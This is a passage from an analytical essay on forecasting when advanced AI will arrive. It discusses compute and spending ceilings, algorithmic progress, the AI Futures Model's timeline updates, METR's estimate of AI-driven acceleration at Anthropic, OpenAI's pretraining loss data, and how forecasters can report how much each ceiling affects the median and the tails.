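C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, A is the gain from algorithms, and F is an unknown function. Proportional growth in A depends on E^λ ÷ A^β, so a positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. This growth can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as E. At recent rates, algorithmic progress gets halfway to this steady state within months.

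Whitfill and colleagues add the observation that time horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates. Together these imply that F is a power law, and that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halved, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute, so a plot of log time horizon against log compute should be a straight line. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for how much data each model had. The line covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it bent slightly at the top before the adjustment. They inferred most of the horizons from other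 benchmarks and do not consider the evidence decisive.

The test also concerns only F. It compares models that use the same algorithms, so it can't show whether finding better algorithms takes more compute. The note assumes that it does, and this assumption matters most for the date. The note acknowledges that the assumption rules out AI systems speeding up software research on a fixed stock of chips.

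Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then took OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 and assumed that growth continued at the 2029–2030 rate after that. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and its growth then slows. Their forecast for when AI can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability is 2033, instead of the 2029 implied by the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

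The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that milestone is further away, so more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown. For illustration, suppose AI can now do two-hour tasks at 50% reliability and 25-minute tasks at 80%, these time horizons double every seven months, and compute growth halves two years from now. Reaching one-month tasks (167 hours of work) then takes 1.7 years longer at 50% and 3.0 years longer at 80%. If the horizons double every four months instead, the delays shrink to less than two months at 50% and about eleven months at 80%.

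The trend has sped up since the note appeared in 2025, and OpenAI has revised its spending plans, so anyone who wants to use the seven-year figure should recalculate it. This is fairly easy with a web tool released by Whitfill and colleagues, which converts any path of spending or compute into a path of time horizons.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also extrapolates the time horizon, but allows for AI systems speeding up AI research. It uses year-by-year projections of the leading company's compute and research staff instead of a fixed ceiling. In these projections, both grow more slowly as chip production, investment, energy and recruitment become harder to expand.

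Its predecessor, built for the *AI 2027* scenario, shows what this changes. With median settings, the older model predicted a "superhuman coder", an AI that far outperforms a company's best programmers, in January 2027. The new model predicts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference of five years like this:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
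| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Compute for experiments counted as an input to software progress | about 1 year |
| Other changes to parameters | about 1 year |

The third row is another version of the link between algorithms and compute, and it moved the date as much as the slowdown in inputs did. The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend matters more than either. In most runs of the model, each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, found that switching to a plain exponential trend moved his date for full coding automation from 2029 to 2034. The same trend with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

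Here too, the tail moves more than the median. Eli Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland then allowed for things outside the model, mainly unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data, and moved the median a year and a half later, to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile 23 years later, to 2085.

In February 2026, the model's developers found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario's final stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They still expected slower growth in training compute and staff to push it later, before accounting for any help from AI.

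Since then the forecasts have moved earlier for other reasons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing new time-horizon data, a faster doubling time and a lower threshold for what counts as automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute automated coding requires. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and the other extrapolates revenue, but the forecast dates hardly changed.

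*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, changed the forecast dates a great deal. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, the update forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down.

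With a date that close, most of the ceilings discussed so far no longer affect the forecast. In the worked example, if algorithms improve twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, AI that needs eight more OOMs arrives in 4.9 years, before spending reaches 1% of GDP. A spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP delays it by only five months. Ceilings would still matter to forecasters who doubt that the acceleration will last, and to the late tail of anyone's forecast. Thomas Kwa's simpler version of the model, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, has eight parameters and puts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

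### The late tail of the Direct Approach

The explicit ceilings in the Direct Approach model affect its tail far more than its median. Epoch AI reports a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084 for transformative AI. The probability of arrival is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, but only 91% by 2100.

Epoch AI's post gives no results without ceilings, but they can be roughly estimated from its equations. The largest training run of 2023 costs $61 million and buys 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If spending grew by 146% a year, the slow end of the model's 80% interval, and neither chips nor algorithms ever improved, the largest training run in 2084 would still use 10⁴⁹ FLOP without a ceiling. Only a simulation with a requirement above that, or with unusually slow spending growth, could give a date that late.

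With the ceilings in place and every input at its middle value, a training run in 2084 can cost at most about $520 billion, and algorithms can be at most 160,000 times as efficient as at the start. That allows 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of effective compute with 2023 chips. The full 250-fold gain from specialised chips raises this to about 8 × 10³⁶, and general improvements in chip speed raise it further. A requirement of 10⁴⁰ FLOP would probably still be out of reach for the rest of the century. Without a ceiling, growth in spending alone would meet that requirement by about 2054.

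So the ceilings cause nearly all of the late tail. Some ceiling has to delay the 2054 run, since it would cost about 200 million times today's gross world product, so the tail isn't a mistake. But the length of the delay depends on the model's least well-supported numbers, including a ceiling on algorithms that came from a staff poll. Once algorithms and specialised chips have reached their ceilings, little is left except general chip progress and economic growth. At 1.9% a year, the economy takes about 120 years to grow tenfold, so moving any of these ceilings by a factor of ten could shift the slowest runs by decades.

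Ceilings barely move the median forecast date. At the middle growth rate, spending in 2029 would be $41 billion without a ceiling, well below the typical ceiling of $185 billion. The smooth function κ lowers that spending by about 10%, which delays arrival by around three weeks. The delay is longer in runs with a much lower ceiling, but few of those runs affect the median.

Epoch AI warns that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very long timelines. They extend trends without modelling the economic processes behind them, so they leave out the extra investment that better AI could attract. A ceiling that rises with AI progress would make very long timelines less likely in the forecast.

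### Can software advance without more compute?

The worked example represents the link between algorithms and compute as a choice between table rows. Researchers argued about that link throughout November 2026, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the study rules out the strong form of the view that compute for experiments is a strict bottleneck, so that faster researchers achieve little without more chips. Progress roughly doubled when AI accelerated the supply of research labour, even though growth in compute had not accelerated. Davidson thinks a bottleneck could appear later, as labour keeps growing faster than compute, and always considered that the most plausible version of the view.

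Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if the company also doubles its research compute. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%.

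Outsiders will find this hard to settle. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the exponents also describe how growth in labour and compute feeds into growth in algorithms, and labour keeps growing at its old rate after spending reaches a ceiling, algorithmic progress would slow by a third. In the R = 8 example, AI would then arrive in 8.7 years with the higher ceiling and 11.5 with the lower one, close to the row where half of algorithmic progress slows with compute. This is probably a better default than either extreme, though AI labour also runs on chips, so it may not keep growing that fast.

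A separate problem is that some algorithms work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains how this can inflate estimates of software progress. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model. The software gain looks like 3.3-fold. But if the company had trained a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 algorithms might have needed just 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5-fold. The smaller figure applies when compute is fixed.

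Davidson made these numbers up and expects the real effect to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. If the numbers were right, using 2.5 instead of 3.3 would lower the rate of algorithmic progress by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. With the lower ceiling, arrival would then take 10.8 years instead of 9.5.

Some direct evidence comes from small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained models on every combination of published training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using the same compute budgets. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well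 below the 3.5-fold a year in the worked example.

The experiment covers only the first stage of training, at a scale tens of millions of times smaller than today's largest runs, and uses public methods that may lag behind those of leading companies. But Patel and Han also argue that research on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing failures that appear only in big runs. Such research does little for a developer whose compute has stopped growing. Better data might still help, and Patel and Han note that automated researchers could find many improvements to data by trial and error.

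### What falling pretraining loss adds

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. It fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

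A scaling law predicts the opposite for steady growth in effective compute. Each tenfold increase removes a fixed share of the remaining loss that training can remove, about 30% with the exponents in the Direct Approach's scaling law, so the falls should get smaller. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had grown tenfold each year before 2026, a fall in loss of 0.022 a year would mean that training could remove only about 0.07 more. The loss has fallen by more than that since February. Those exponents come from internet text and may not fit OpenAI's code, but the mismatch suggests that effective compute for pretraining had been growing much more slowly than the headline trend in compute.

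That fits an explanation from the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. It then fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused compute to train on. If so, much of the steep fall is catching up, and it depended on having more compute available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and a large improvement since. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

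A plot of loss against date can't show whether better algorithms or more compute lowered the loss. A useful test would be to train small models with each year's methods and the same compute, as Davidson proposes. Until a company publishes a test like this, a forecaster shouldn't treat the sevenfold acceleration as a sevenfold increase in g.

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 but had nearly the same loss.

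Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. This suggests that training after pretraining might sustain about half the rate of progress if a ceiling stopped pretraining from improving. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the estimate doesn't show how fast models would improve with a fixed number of chips.

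### Reporting how much each ceiling matters

A forecaster can show how much each ceiling matters by rerunning the model without it, then with it ten times higher and ten times lower. The forecaster should report the median and both tails for every run, because a ceiling that barely changes the median can determine the 90th percentile.

This illustration keeps the growth rates from the worked example and assumes that R has 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 2, 6 and 10 OOMs. It caps spending at 0.1% of GDP and algorithmic gains at 4 OOMs. The table gives the years until arrival.

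| Version | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ceilings | 1.8 | 6.6 | 31 |
| No spending ceiling | 1.8 | 5.5 | 11 |
| No algorithm ceiling | 1.8 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Neither ceiling | 1.8 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Spending ceiling ten times higher | 1.8 | 5.5 | 24 |
| Spending ceiling ten times lower | 2.2 | 10.4 | 38 |
| Algorithm ceiling ten times higher | 1.8 | 6.6 | 24 |
| Algorithm ceiling ten times lower | 1.8 | 10.4 | 38 |
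| Both ceilings, algorithms slow with compute | 1.8 | 10.5 | 31 |

The first row is lopsided in the same way as the Direct Approach's results. Removing either ceiling alone brings the 90th percentile forward by about 20 years, but removing both brings it forward by only 22. The effects aren't additive because the long delay occurs only when both ceilings apply at once and only chips are still improving. A report that removed ceilings one at a time would make each look responsible for almost the whole tail, so it should also include a version with no ceilings.

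The effects on the median are also uneven. Raising the spending ceiling tenfold brings the median forward by about a year, while lowering it tenfold delays the median by almost four years. The last row adds the assumption that the earlier result depended on. This delays the median by four years but doesn't change the 90th percentile, because algorithms reach their ceiling in those runs with or without the assumption.

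Forecasts with different ceilings should use the same random draws, so that differences between them come from the ceilings and not from chance. In August 2023 Epoch AI changed how it seeded its simulations because consecutive runs with the same settings sometimes gave identical results. Independent draws suit a single forecast but add noise to a comparison. With 10,000 independent runs, the estimated probability of arrival by a given date has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points near the 90th percentile. In the Direct Approach, where the probability takes fifty years to rise six percentage points, an error of that size moves the 90th percentile by two or three years.

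The report should give the probability of arrival by a few fixed dates as well as percentiles, because a change of one percentage point in probability can move a late percentile by eight years. If the inputs have their own distributions, the forecaster should also vary slow growth rates, which can act as hidden ceilings. The 2022 tournament's slow spending growth had this effect in Cotra's model.

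The forecast's percentiles have to count the runs in which AI never arrives. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled its results so that AI arrived by 2100 in every run. Doing the same to the current figures would drop the 9% of runs in which AI arrives later or never, which are the runs that the ceilings delayed most. The 90th percentile would then be the date by which AI had arrived in 82% of all runs. AI arrives by 2050 in more than 85% of runs, so the 90th percentile would move from 2084 to some time before 2050.
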